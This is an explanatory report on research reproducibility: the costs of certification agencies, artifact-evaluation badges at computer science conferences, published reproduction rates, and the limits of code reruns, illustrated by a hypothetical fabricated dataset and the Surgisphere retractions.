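The fixed cost is €50,000 for equipment, software, administration and part of two salaries. Each paper costs another €161, made up of 10 hours of work at €15 an hour and €11 of computing. The 10 hours are twice what Vilhuber reported for his team at Cornell. The paper attributes the difference to cascad's larger share of confidential data and to authors who do not follow the guidelines. It gives a rough figure of €5,000 for access to each new dataset.

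The number of datasets grows more slowly than the number of papers, because a team that has paid for access once can use it again. The model assumes that 40% of papers use restricted data and that each of these picks one of 50 datasets at random. The expected number of datasets that a team needs for n papers is then

50 × [1 − (49/50)^(0.4n)]

Suppose one team checks all 1,032 papers that the American Economic Association's main journals would publish in three years. It would need nearly all 50 datasets, at a cost of €250,000. The fixed cost raises the total to €300,000, or €291 per paper, and labour and computing add €161, for an average of €452. If two teams share the work equally, each still needs almost every dataset, and the average rises to €735. If a single team also checks the other four leading economics journals, it spreads the €300,000 over 1,815 papers, and the average falls to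 €326.

*The Economics of Computational Reproducibility* (Hurlin, Colliard and Pérignon, 2024), a later version of the paper, concludes that coordination among journals could halve the cost of verification. For 12 leading journals, Pérignon puts the cost at $763 per paper with separate teams and $330 with one shared team.

It is hard to dispute that pooling saves money, but the amount depends heavily on the data costs, which make up more than half of the total in the example with 1,032 papers. The paper's figure of 50 datasets is tentative, and CASD alone hosts data from 378 sources. If one accreditation opens all of those, the model may overestimate what an agency has to pay for access. If many sources need separate permission, pooling would still save money, but the average cost per paper would be much higher. The $330 is also an average over all papers, most of which use data that anyone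 can share, so it is a poor guide to the price of checking one paper that uses confidential data. CASD and cascad now charge up to €2,500 for that.

Even when a check costs little, someone has to ask for it, and Colliard and colleagues use a second model to argue that journals will ask for too little checking. An author can submit a paper to only one journal at a time, while a reader can subscribe to several, so journals compete harder for authors than for readers. Preparing code for others takes time and exposes mistakes, so a journal can attract papers by demanding less, even if its readers would prefer more. The paper suggests that a common standard could solve this, or a journal prestigious enough that authors will accept its rules, such as the *American Economic Review*, which began to require data and code in 2004.

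Authors seem unlikely to share their code and data voluntarily. The *Journal of Financial Economics* encouraged authors to share both but did not require it, and only 67 of the 1,347 papers it published between January 2010 and September 2020 had either on its website. Authors who want a certificate can have their code checked without publishing it, but they have to pay for the check. Pérignon thinks it natural that authors pay when they choose to have a paper certified. When a journal makes the check compulsory, he proposes that journals and research funders share the cost, because reproducible research also benefits people who never paid for it.

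## How do computer science conferences certify software and data that cannot be released?

Many computer science conferences, which publish much of the field's research, ask volunteers to test the software and data behind accepted papers and award badges for what they confirm. Several security conferences let authors show reviewers material that nobody else will see, so a paper can earn a badge for results that readers cannot check. Few authors seem to do this. A badge covers less than a certificate from cascad, because reviewers only have to confirm a paper's main claims, sometimes with a smaller version of the experiment.

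Computer scientists call this process artifact evaluation, and the volunteers who do it form an artifact evaluation committee. *Artifact Review and Badging*, a reviewer guide from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated, such as software, a dataset or a script. The conference ESEC/FSE piloted the process in 2011, and according to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026), it is now standard at the major software engineering conferences.

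### From acceptance to badge

Under the *Call for Artifacts* for NDSS 2026, a security conference, teams in the summer round heard about their papers on 2 July 2025 and then had two weeks to submit an artifact. Those that did chose which badges to apply for and wrote an appendix of up to two pages, which listed the hardware and software reviewers would need and the main claims the artifact could reproduce.

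The reviewers spent the first week checking that they could open the artifact, build the software and run a small example, which the conference calls "kicking the tires". This catches a missing file or a broken link while the authors still have time to fix it. OSDI, an operating systems conference, suggests that authors write instructions for a basic test that takes about half an hour, according to USENIX, the association that runs it.

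Reviewers then run the experiments and write to the authors whenever they get stuck. The reviewers know the authors' identities but stay anonymous themselves. At USENIX Security, another of the association's conferences, this exchange lasts about four weeks. USENIX's *Submission instructions* tell committee members to help authors improve the artifact until it meets the requirements for the badges.

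USENIX lets authors help evaluators get an artifact working, but makes them deposit the improved version in a permanent archive before they get the badge. Readers of a public artifact therefore benefit from the repairs. If the artifact stays private, readers cannot tell whether it would have worked without the authors' help. The American Economic Association, by contrast, does not let its outside verifiers take code or instructions directly from authors.

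The committees are large because each member usually takes only one to three artifacts. EuroSys, a systems conference, had 98 members in 2025. IEEE S&P, a security conference, lists more than 80 for 2027. Most are at universities, a few work for companies, and two list no institution. At least two members review each artifact.

Finally, the committee decides on each badge separately. At most conferences, its decisions don't affect whether the paper is published. For USENIX Security 2026, however, the committee had to confirm that the artifact was available before the authors submitted the final paper, and the conference could withdraw its acceptance if they failed this check. Tests of whether the artifact worked came later and were optional.

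### What each badge means

ACM recommends three types of badge, two of which have two levels. A paper can earn one type without the others.

| Badge | What it means | Must the artifact be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put the artifact in a permanent public archive | Yes |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | Reviewers found it documented, consistent with the paper, complete and able to run | No |
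| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | It is also documented and organised well enough for others to build on | No |
| Results Validated: Reproduced | Someone else obtained the main results, partly by using the authors' artifact | No |
| Results Validated: Replicated | Someone else obtained the main results without the authors' artifact | No |

The Available badge certifies only that the public can access an artifact. SPLASH, which hosts a conference on programming languages, gives it even to artifacts that nobody has evaluated. For the Functional badge, the 2026 *Call for Artifacts* from CGO, a conference on compilers, requires only that authors give reviewers access. A private program that reviewers have run successfully can therefore earn the Functional and Reproduced badges.

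The OSDI organisers moved from one badge to three partly to encourage authors who could not share everything, according to sysartifacts, a website about artifact evaluation at systems conferences.

Badge names can still confuse readers. In August 2020, ACM swapped the terms "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other fields (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). CGO's 2026 call uses both words for the same badge.

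The Results Reproduced badge is the closest equivalent to a reproducibility certificate. A committee awards it, and the conference names the committee's members but doesn't tell readers which of them reviewed a particular paper. The standard is looser than cascad's, where the reviewer checks every number in the tables. ACM accepts differences that are normal for the type of experiment, as long as the paper's main claims still hold. The privacy journal PoPETs suggests a tolerance of 5% for numerical claims and lets reviewers consider qualitative agreement when an artifact cannot meet it.

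When a paper measures how fast a program runs, reviewers have to accept somewhat different results, since their computers will differ from the authors'. Reviewers are also volunteers with limited time and equipment, so NDSS asks for experiments that take at most a day on an ordinary desktop computer with eight cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. If the original experiment took longer, the authors design a smaller version and explain why it still supports the paper, so the badge may be based on an experiment that is not in the paper.

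### Rules for material that authors cannot release

USENIX required authors at its 2026 security conference to publish their artifacts or explain in the submitted paper why they could not. Acceptable reasons could include licences, non-disclosure agreements and ethical concerns, such as those raised by releasing interview transcripts or zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed). The paper's reviewers judged the explanation. If they rejected it, the authors had to provide the artifacts or the paper would not be published.

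An exemption covered only the sensitive part of an artifact, so authors with a proprietary dataset still had to publish their source code. USENIX recommended putting sensitive files in a separate archive record where readers have to request access, and threatened to withdraw the paper if authors restricted anything else. Authors could still earn the Functional and Results Reproduced badges for artifacts they could not publish.

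The rules for 2027 make the artifact part of the paper's review. In *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), USENIX gives authors three days after the paper deadline to upload their artifacts. It asks them to submit even material they will never publish, if they can, because such material helps reviewers judge the paper. The accepted reasons for not publishing now include "adversarial risk" and harm to the people studied. Only the reviewers assigned to the paper may see the files.

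NDSS is more permissive and lets authors submit proprietary models, data and code for evaluation without publishing any of it. IEEE S&P has become stricter. For 2026, its *Artifact Evaluation Process* allowed proprietary material but expected authors to publish meaningful parts of the artifact, and the committee could withhold badges if they published too little. Under the 2027 call, the committee will not evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public. The call gives no reason, but volunteers may reasonably object to spending days on something that only the authors can use.

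For long-running studies of personal data, PoPETs asks authors to publish anonymised raw data unless law, privacy or ethics forbids it. If they cannot, they supply dummy or synthetic data. For interview studies, authors publish transcripts only if the participants agreed, but they should still publish their questionnaires and analysis scripts.

Conferences also disagree about what counts as available. USENIX appears to accept an archive record where the authors approve each request for the sensitive files. PoPETs does not consider such a record public and does not give it the Available badge. When publishing the artifact could endanger someone, PoPETs lets authors skip that badge and still apply for the other two.

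### How reviewers get access

The simplest method is to send reviewers a copy of the artifact, which they run on their own computers or on machines that the conference provides. Because reviewers control the environment, they can see whether the artifact depends on something missing from the package. But every reviewer then has a copy of the files.

NDSS and USENIX let authors give reviewers remote access to a machine with unusual hardware. Remote access could also keep confidential data in one place. However, the authors run the machine, so it may contain files that are missing from the package, whereas CASD sets up a new machine for each certification. For software that runs only on a commercial cloud service, PoPETs has a confidential field where authors enter account details or access keys. The authors have to pay for enough computing credit to run the experiments.

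NDSS may also agree to a video call when an experiment needs something like a modified phone. The reviewer can ask the authors to repeat a step or change a setting, but the authors still operate the equipment. The call shows the reviewer that the system works, but it is much weaker evidence that someone could get the same result from the written instructions.

When reviewers cannot see the real material, they can test the code on a substitute. PoPETs asks authors who cannot share a proprietary model to supply a dummy model, even if it performs worse. It divides an experiment into stages, such as collecting data, processing it and drawing the figures. If one stage cannot run on the real data, authors supply a simplified version of that stage along with the real stage's output. Reviewers can then run the later stages on real intermediate results.

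Giving reviewers the intermediate results is better than testing everything on dummy data, because they can check that the final figures follow from those results, though they still have to trust the authors about where the results came from. The Functional badge fits this situation well, since it does not cover the published numbers.

The badge looks the same whichever method the reviewers used. An older version of ACM's policy, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), let each conference decide the procedure and recommended linking every badge to a short explanation of it. Readers could not learn from a general explanation whether the reviewers of a particular paper used the real data, so the appendix would have to include that information.

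### How many papers take part

NDSS tripled the number of artifacts it evaluated in two years, according to *NDSS — Artifact Evaluation*, a page of statistics on the conference.

| Year | Artifacts evaluated | Available | Functional | Results Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38 | 36 | 36 | 26 |
| 2025 | 63 | 61 | 59 | 45 |
| 2026 | 114 | 112 | 97 | 70 |

Only six of the 215 artifacts, just under 3%, did not get the Available badge. For 2025, secartifacts, a website that collects results from security conferences, reports that every request for the badge succeeded, so nobody requested it for the other two artifacts. The conference does evaluate artifacts that are not released, but it has little experience of doing so. Researchers who cannot publish their artifacts may not realise that they are eligible, or may see little point in applying.

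By the same figures, 90% of requests for the Results Reproduced badge succeeded in 2025. That implies 50 requests, so nobody requested the badge for the other 13 artifacts. *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (2021) likewise found that most artifacts receive the badges their authors request. Authors choose the badges they expect to get and have weeks to fix problems, so high success rates do not necessarily mean that reviewing is weak. But these rates would be a poor estimate of how often published results reproduce in general.

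The share with the Results Reproduced badge fell from 71% to 61% in 2026, possibly because reviewers became stricter, the newer artifacts were worse, or fewer authors applied.

### What reviewers check, and how consistently

ACM's criteria describe what each badge means but not how reviewers should verify it. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* argues that reviewers therefore rely on their own experience, especially when an artifact runs but its results differ somewhat from the paper's. *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people were unsure how thorough a review should be, and in which reviewers misunderstood what authors intended.

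Even people who know the system well disagree about its purpose. At a 2023 panel of systems researchers, nobody in the audience seemed to know whom ACM had consulted about the badges, according to the *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (2023). Attendees worried that readers would see a paper as less rigorous if it lacked any of the three badges.

A conference could measure consistency by giving the same artifacts to two committees and counting how often their badges differed, but none seems to have published such a test. PoPETs' 5% rule probably makes reviews more consistent, since two reviewers can at least apply the same number.

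*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Olszewski and colleagues spent over eight person-years checking nearly 750 papers on AI in computer security, from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 40% of the papers came with artifacts.

Two later papers describe this study's findings on the effect of committees differently. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) reports that introducing committees brought no statistically significant improvement in whether artifacts were available or worked. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that evaluation makes reproduction more likely to succeed. The two summaries may refer to different outcomes, so both could be right.

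An artifact that reproduces once may still be hard to use. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 badged artifacts from two conferences and found considerable room for improvement, according to ISI's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*.

### Reviewing dangerous artifacts

Some security research produces software that is destructive by design. USENIX and NDSS tell authors to flag such software clearly when they submit it, so that reviewers can protect their computers before installing it. To keep the software from spreading, the conferences rely on confidentiality. USENIX instructs reviewers to treat artifacts as confidential and to keep no part of them afterwards, and it mentions that artifacts may include exploits under embargo.

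These are promises from volunteers, and the rules include no procedure for checking that a reviewer has deleted the files. CASD relies less on trust, since the data cannot leave the machine its reviewer uses. The conferences do not seem to publish figures on leaks, so it is hard to know how well their approach works.

Anonymous reviewing makes it harder to control access more strictly. Conferences tell authors not to track visitors to their artifacts, because the records could reveal who the reviewers are. But when the material is dangerous, someone ought to have a record of who opened which file and when. The conference could keep that record without showing it to the authors. PoPETs already offers reviewers virtual machines, which would be a natural place to log access.

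Committees are also not set up to find dangers that authors fail to mention. Rani scanned 1,388 artifacts published between 2023 and 2025 at four leading security conferences, and the tools flagged 132,431 possible security problems. About 45% of the findings the study then examined were relevant to security. Most of this is careless code that could put later users at risk, not deliberately harmful software. Still, the results show that a badge is not evidence that an artifact is safe to publish. A mistake would also be difficult to undo, because other people had copied the artifacts' GitHub repositories 23,280 times.

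Conferences usually handle exploits by delaying publication. IEEE S&P will evaluate an exploit under embargo because the authors can publish it once the software's maker has had time to fix the flaw. But no fix would make it safe to publish some material, such as instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. The IEEE S&P model does not suit such material because the conference expects every artifact it evaluates to become public eventually. The NDSS rules would allow a private review, but they would give the files to volunteers whom the conference chose to test software rather than to protect dangerous information.

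## How often do results reproduce, and does checking help?

Researchers who rerun the code behind published papers have reproduced the reported results at rates ranging from 7% to 95%. The lowest rates come from journals where many authors never supplied working files. The highest comes from a journal that requires those files, but that rate excludes papers whose data the reviewers could not get. There seems to be no published rate for restricted data alone. Checks do get some replication packages fixed, but careful authors may also prefer journals that check, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the checks.

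### Early attempts

*Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reviews almost four decades of attempts to reproduce published results. In 1986 Dewald and colleagues assessed the first 54 papers that fell under the data policy of the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*. Only eight had enough material for an attempt, and four of those reproduced without major problems. McCullough and colleagues later tried the same journal's papers from 1996 to 2002. Only 62 of the 186 empirical papers had an archive of code and data, and 14 of those 62 reproduced. At the *Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis Review*, 9 of 125 papers with an archive reproduced.

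Later studies found higher but still low reproduction rates. Chang and Li reproduced 22 of 67 macroeconomics papers, or 33%. Gertler and colleagues reproduced 37% of 203 economics papers from 2016, none of which used restricted data, but only 14% from the raw data. Many replication packages begin with a dataset that the authors have already cleaned and merged, so running the code from there cannot reveal a mistake in the cleaning.

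The 14% is presumably the bottom of Pérignon's range for economics and finance. The top, 52%, comes from a finance study he co-wrote. Brodeur, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis*, put the range in earlier economics studies at 14% to 43%.

### One dataset and 168 teams

Differences in published papers' data, age and journal rules could all contribute to a low reproduction rate. The finance study held most of these constant by using the project behind *Non-Standard Errors*, in which 168 research teams each answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* (Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that when cascad ran every team's code on the raw data, 52% of the 1,008 results came out exactly the same. Another 11% differed only slightly,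 according to Fišar and colleagues.

Results reproduced more often when the researchers were better at coding or put in more effort. They reproduced less often when the question was more technical or the code more complex. Reproducibility had no apparent link to the researchers' seniority or to peer reviewers' ratings of the teams' work. The missing link to ratings suggests that referees may not be able to spot unreliable code by reading the paper.

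Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues also found that results far from what most teams reported were less likely to reproduce, so an unusual finding is a good candidate for a rerun. Journals also cannot rely on authors to know whether their own code works, because the teams were strongly overconfident about it.

cascad's founders are among the authors, and they run an agency that benefits if people think reproducibility is a problem. But whether two numbers match exactly leaves little room for judgement, so this probably did not affect the 52%.

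The rate still depends on what counts as a failure. In the blog post *Reproducible Science*, Menkveld (2023), one of the co-authors, gives a failure rate of 29.1% for the same project. Even if the slightly different results count as successes, 37% of the 1,008 failed, so he must be using another measure, which he does not define. He gives a similar rate, 30.3%, for papers that cascad checked for economics journals, so the teams in the experiment seem not to have been unusually careless.

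### *Management Science* before and after its policy

Until 2019, *Management Science* encouraged authors to share their data but did not require it. For papers submitted from June 2019, it required them to provide code and data before publication, with exceptions for data they could not share. Fišar and colleagues recruited more than 700 volunteers to test papers from both periods. The volunteers worked only from the posted material and were not allowed to contact the authors. The median volunteer spent four hours on the task.

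A paper counted as reproduced if every result in the main text matched exactly, or if any differences were too small to change its conclusions. The share of papers that reproduced depends on which papers are included in the total.

| Papers counted | Before the policy | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6.6% of 332 | 67.5% of 419 |
| Papers with a replication package | 55% of 40 | 67.5% of 419 |
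| Papers whose data and software reviewers could obtain | 76% of 29 | 95.3% of 297 |

The jump in the top row mostly reflects that only 12% of authors had supplied a package voluntarily. Among papers with a package, the improvement is not statistically significant.

Under the policy, reviewers could not get some or all of the data for 29% of papers. Some of the missing data was confidential, and some was in commercial databases to which the reviewer had no subscription. Reviewers failed to reproduce 136 papers, most of which they could not test. Access to data was an obstacle for 88% of the 136, and results that differed from the published ones were the main reason for failure in only 4%.

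The journal's staff had begun to encourage authors with unshareable data to provide log files, which record what a program printed when the authors ran it. Reviewers judged that 60% of the papers they could not verify were consistent with such logs. A matching log makes a copying error unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence than a rerun because it comes from the authors and doesn't show that the code works on anyone else's computer.

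Fišar and colleagues also had two reviewers independently assess each of 294 papers, and the reviewers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper had at least largely reproduced. The 95% rate uses the more favourable report where they disagreed. Using the less favourable one lowers it to 91%, so disagreement between reviewers affects the rate far less than access to the data does.

### Recent papers in leading journals

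*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) tested 110 papers published in 2022 and 2023 by 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The Institute for Replication, which organises such tests, recruited many of the testing teams through one-day events called replication games. Teams usually chose a paper from a shortlist about three weeks before the event. They spent an average of 13 working days on it.

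More than 85% of the published claims reproduced. Teams repaired small problems, such as a wrong file path or a missing software package, and did not count them as failures. They counted a paper as a failure if some of its code or data were missing, or if the code would not run or gave inconsistent results. Nine of the 12 journals check reproducibility before publication, so someone had probably run most of these packages before. A paper could pass a careful check by the journal and still fail later if the journal had private access to data that the public package leaves out.

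The teams then changed the analysis in ways they considered reasonable, such as adding control variables or dropping outliers. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. The rate dropped to 45% when teams changed how the outcome was measured. The median effect, however, was 99% of its published size. Teams with more coding experience found less robust results, so 72% may be somewhat too high.

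About a quarter of the studies contained coding errors, not counting trivial ones such as broken file paths. As with the French dividend paper, just rerunning the code would not necessarily have exposed them.

These journals are not typical. Miske, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published by 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Data were available for only 144 papers, and the team found source data to rebuild the dataset for 38 more. It assessed 143 of these 182 papers. About 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately, defined as within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value (a measure of statistical significance). The team therefore showed that below 18% of the 600 sampled papers were at least approximately reproducible.

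### Why the rates cannot be compared

Suppose a paper has ten main results, and a rerun matches nine exactly and narrowly misses the tenth. Counting individual results, as the finance study did, gives a success rate of 90%. Fišar and colleagues would call the whole paper largely reproduced if its conclusions still stood. Someone who requires every main result to match would say the paper failed to reproduce.

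| Study | What it tested | Standard for success | Treatment of missing data | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues | 1,008 results from one dataset | Exact match | No data missing | 52% |
| Fišar and colleagues | *Management Science* papers under the 2019 policy | Same conclusions | Left out / counted as failure | 95% / 68% |
| Miske and colleagues | 143 papers from a random sample | Approximate match | Left out | 74% |
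| Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues | 110 papers in leading journals | Published results regenerated, after small repairs | Counted as failure | 85% |
| Brodeur, Sung and colleagues | 411 volunteer reproductions in economics | All key results examined | Counted as failure | 30% |

The last two rows are the most striking because Brodeur, Vilhuber and two other researchers worked on both studies. Brodeur, Sung and colleagues collected their reproductions through a public website where volunteers record what they managed to reproduce. Volunteers reproduced all the key results from the raw data for 14% of the economics papers. For another 16%, they could do so only from data that the authors had already processed.

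Brodeur, Sung and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the choice of journals, since the study with the 85% rate mostly targeted journals that do their own checks. The stricter standard probably contributes too. The website's rate could also be lower because some volunteers gave up early, whereas the teams at the replication games had colleagues and a deadline. The two figures alone don't show how much each factor matters.

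### The missing rate for restricted data

The 85% rate is a poor guide to papers that use restricted data. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues acknowledge that their sample over-represents public data and that their rate may be "an optimistic upper bound". This bias is hard to avoid with their method, because a team that picks a paper three weeks before an event will not pick one whose data take three to six months to get. About a quarter of teams said the time needed to reproduce the results influenced their choice.

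They also found that robustness did not depend on data availability. They compared packages in their sample that included raw data with packages that did not, so we can infer little from this finding about papers whose data only approved researchers can open.

Earlier studies have the same gap. Gertler and colleagues excluded restricted data. Herbert and colleagues found that only 162 of 303 papers from the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* used data that were neither confidential nor proprietary. They fully reproduced 42% of those 162 and partly reproduced another 43%, but these rates don't cover the other 141 papers, almost half of the total.

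Reviewers could not verify about 122 of the 419 *Management Science* papers under the policy. The journal's true reproduction rate could therefore be anywhere from 68%, if all 122 would have failed, to 97%, if all would have succeeded.

cascad's work for journals is probably the closest anyone has come to a measurement. But the 30.3% failure rate does not separate restricted data from data that the authors could share, and CASD does not seem to report how many attempts at certification fail.

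Results from restricted data may reproduce less often than results from public data. Fewer people have tried to run the code, so problems such as a missing file are more likely to have gone unnoticed. Administrative records also tend to need a lot of processing, and the finance teams' more complex code failed more often. But a secure data centre keeps the raw files and the software in one place, which removes some common causes of failure. The factors that make restricted data harder to reproduce from seem likely to outweigh this advantage, but that is a guess.

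Substituting other data does not solve the problem. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce the main estimates of finance papers. They succeeded for 45% of claims with the exact data and 33% with alternative data, though an adjusted comparison cuts the gap to about five percentage points. This test differed from rerunning the authors' code, partly because journal websites blocked the agents from downloading some of it. An estimate that changes with different data may still be reproducible with the original data.

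### Does checking cause the improvement?

Papers from journals with stricter data and code policies reproduce more often. Miske and colleagues found higher reproduction rates at journals that require data sharing. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021) compared journals with different policies and concluded that requiring open data helps, but less than reviewing or verifying the code.

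These comparisons cannot show that the policies caused the difference. Skilled and diligent researchers write code that reproduces more often, as the finance study found. They also have less to fear from a check, so they may be more willing to submit to a journal that does one. That journal would then have a higher reproduction rate even if its checks achieved nothing. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* (2026), a summary of the work by Miske and colleagues, calls it plausible that sharing data and code raises reproducibility but says the causal relationship needs more research.

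The *Management Science* results are some evidence that selection is not the whole explanation. Before the policy, only volunteers supplied a package, and one would expect them to be more careful than the average author. When reviewers could get the data and software, 76% of the volunteers' papers reproduced, compared with 95% of papers once everyone had to supply a package. If selection explained everything, the rate should have fallen when packages became mandatory.

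The earlier group has only 29 papers, however, and Fišar and colleagues caution that their data cannot establish a causal effect. Researchers' attitudes may have changed over the same period, and older code may fail because software has changed since. The journal's volunteer staff checked whether each package was complete and tried to run the code if the data were there, but did not compare the output with the paper. A high rate therefore seems possible without certifying every result when the data can be shared, but staff cannot try the code when the data are restricted.

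The timing of improvements at other journals also suggests that checking helps. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues found that 59% of papers in the 12 journals they studied came with a replication folder in 2014, and close to 90% did from 2021 to 2023. At journals that appointed a data editor in this period, much of the improvement came within the first year, and authors' habits rarely change that quickly on their own. But these figures only measure whether a folder exists, not whether it works.

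The most convincing evidence follows the same papers through a check, because the authors are the same before and after. Eubank found that of 24 papers that went through the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*'s review of data and code, only four had packages that reproduced the results without changes. The authors had already chosen the journal and submitted their files, so selection cannot explain why the other 20 packages needed changes. The American Economic Association's office also has authors improve their packages before publication, according to the AEA Data Editor's *impacts of aea data editing*.

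Checks therefore seem almost certain to fix some packages that would otherwise have been published broken. It is less clear how much they raise the overall reproduction rate, or whether authors prepare better files because they expect a check. A journal could find out by randomly choosing which accepted papers to rerun and later asking outsiders to test both groups.

The American association's log of its checks might already contain much of the answer for restricted data. If the log distinguishes a paper's first report from its last, someone could compare the two for papers whose confidential data the office obtained. That would give reproduction rates before and after checking, but only for data whose owners were willing to give a checker access.

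## What can a valid certificate fail to catch?

A paper can pass a rerun with every number matching and still be wrong. A rerun establishes that one version of the code, applied to one set of data files, gives the reported numbers within a stated tolerance. If C is the code, D the data, T a reported number and ε the tolerance, the verifier has shown that

|C(D) − T| ≤ ε

for every number checked. The verifier has not shown that D describes anything real, that C carries out the analysis described in the paper, or that this analysis can answer the question. Nor does the verifier know which results the authors left out. Pérignon accepts this limit and calls the task "entirely distinct from the evaluation of a manuscript's scientific merit".

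### Invented data

Suppose an economist claims that new scheduling software raised sales at a chain of shops. She has no data, so she makes up a growth rate for each of eight shops. The chain's real records, which she has never seen, look quite different.

| Shop | New software? | Sales growth in her file | Sales growth in the chain's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | Yes | 8% | 1% |
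| 3 | Yes | 9% | 4% |
| 4 | Yes | 9% | 2% |
| 5 | No | 1% | 2% |
| 6 | No | 2% | 3% |
| 7 | No | 2% | 1% |
| 8 | No | 3% | 3% |

Her code subtracts average growth in the shops without the software from average growth in the shops with it. On her file this gives 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8, which she reports. A verifier who runs her code on her file will also get exactly 6. Even a tolerance of zero would not help, because the number in the paper came from the same file. A real study might have thousands of shops, but a short program can generate data for that many at random around any averages she likes. She then deletes that program and submits the data file and the analysis code.

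Invented data may even pass more easily than real data. Real records often come in several files with gaps and inconsistent names, and the code that cleans and merges them can break in many places. Someone who invents data can make one tidy file that doesn't need this code.

Now suppose the verifier gets the records from the chain and runs the same code on them. The averages are 2.5 and 2.25, so the difference is a quarter of a point and the paper fails the check. cascad's reviewers work this way at CASD, where the centre gives them a fresh copy of the raw data. Pérignon compares a verifier's report to an auditor's, but a company's auditor normally asks the bank to confirm a balance as well as checking the company's addition.

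Fresh data also expose changes that an author made by hand to genuine records, but not changes made by the code itself.

A mismatch does not prove fraud either. In the French customs case, the author's extract and CASD's differed slightly even though they were supposed to contain the same data. Providers could prevent this confusion by keeping a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) of the file they gave the author. A company that refuses to show a verifier its data might still agree to confirm the fingerprint.

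### Real data and wrong conclusions

The provider's records can be wrong too. If the chain's tills counted returned goods as sales, the author and the verifier would both analyse the same wrong figures. Even a rerun from the raw records cannot catch an error made in collecting them.

There is often little to check the first file against. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, a review of 786 retracted papers in clinical research, found that 608 used primary data. Of these, 95% did not report how the data were collected and stored. The review covered only retracted papers, so it does not show whether other papers do better or worse.

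Code can also differ from the paper's description of it, as with the mislabelled control variable in the French dividend paper. The cascad rule on matching variable names would not catch this error, because a wrong label passes if the author uses it in both the paper and the code. To catch it, someone has to read the lines that create the variable.

A poor method reproduces as well as a good one. If the chain gave the software to its most promising shops first, those shops might have grown faster anyway, and a rerun would reproduce the misleading difference. Vilhuber notes that some people with access to the US Energy Information Administration's restricted data have had well-documented disagreements about how to analyse it. Running each side's code would not settle such a dispute. Results that depend on the choice of method appear to be common, since more than a quarter of significant estimates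 in the 2026 robustness tests did not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. A badly designed test of an AI model can likewise produce the same score every time.

Selective reporting is even harder to detect from a rerun. Suppose the economist has the chain's real records and the software has no effect on any outcome. If she tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. She can report that one, delete the code for the other 19 and get a certificate. She might get it even if she left the code in, because a verifier compares the output only with what the paper reports. If she had publicly registered a plan before seeing the data, comparing it with the paper would expose the omission, but a rerun doesn't include that comparison.

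Catching most of these problems takes a reader who knows the subject. But a journal can make invented data much harder to pass off by changing where the verifier gets the files. Two well-known scandals suggest how much that would help.

### Surgisphere

In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to a higher risk of death in COVID-19 patients, and the World Health Organization paused its hydroxychloroquine trials. The study's hospital records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors.

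Critics soon doubted that the records were genuine, partly because the data placed an Asian hospital in Australia. More than 100 clinicians and scientists signed an open letter asking for independent validation, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. Desai's three co-authors then arranged an outside review with his consent.

In *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) say they wanted the reviewers to find out where the data had come from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit, saying this would break client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew, and the three authors retracted the original paper.

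The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published another study that used Surgisphere's data. Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) retracted it that same week in *Retraction: Cardiovascular Disease, Drug Therapy, and Mortality in Covid-19*, explaining that not all of the authors had received the raw data and that no outside auditor could obtain it.

A rerun alone would have covered only the last of the reviewers' three tasks. If Surgisphere had sent them code and an anonymised file that produced the published tables, the study would have passed, whether or not the patients existed. By rerunning the code, the reviewers would have caught a table that no file could produce, or a mistake in copying the results.

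Requiring a rerun before publication might still have stopped the study, since Surgisphere could have refused then too. But an honest company with real hospital contracts might give the same reason for refusing. The American Economic Association's journals sometimes publish papers after such a refusal, so a refusal would stop a paper only if the journal had decided in advance not to publish without a rerun.

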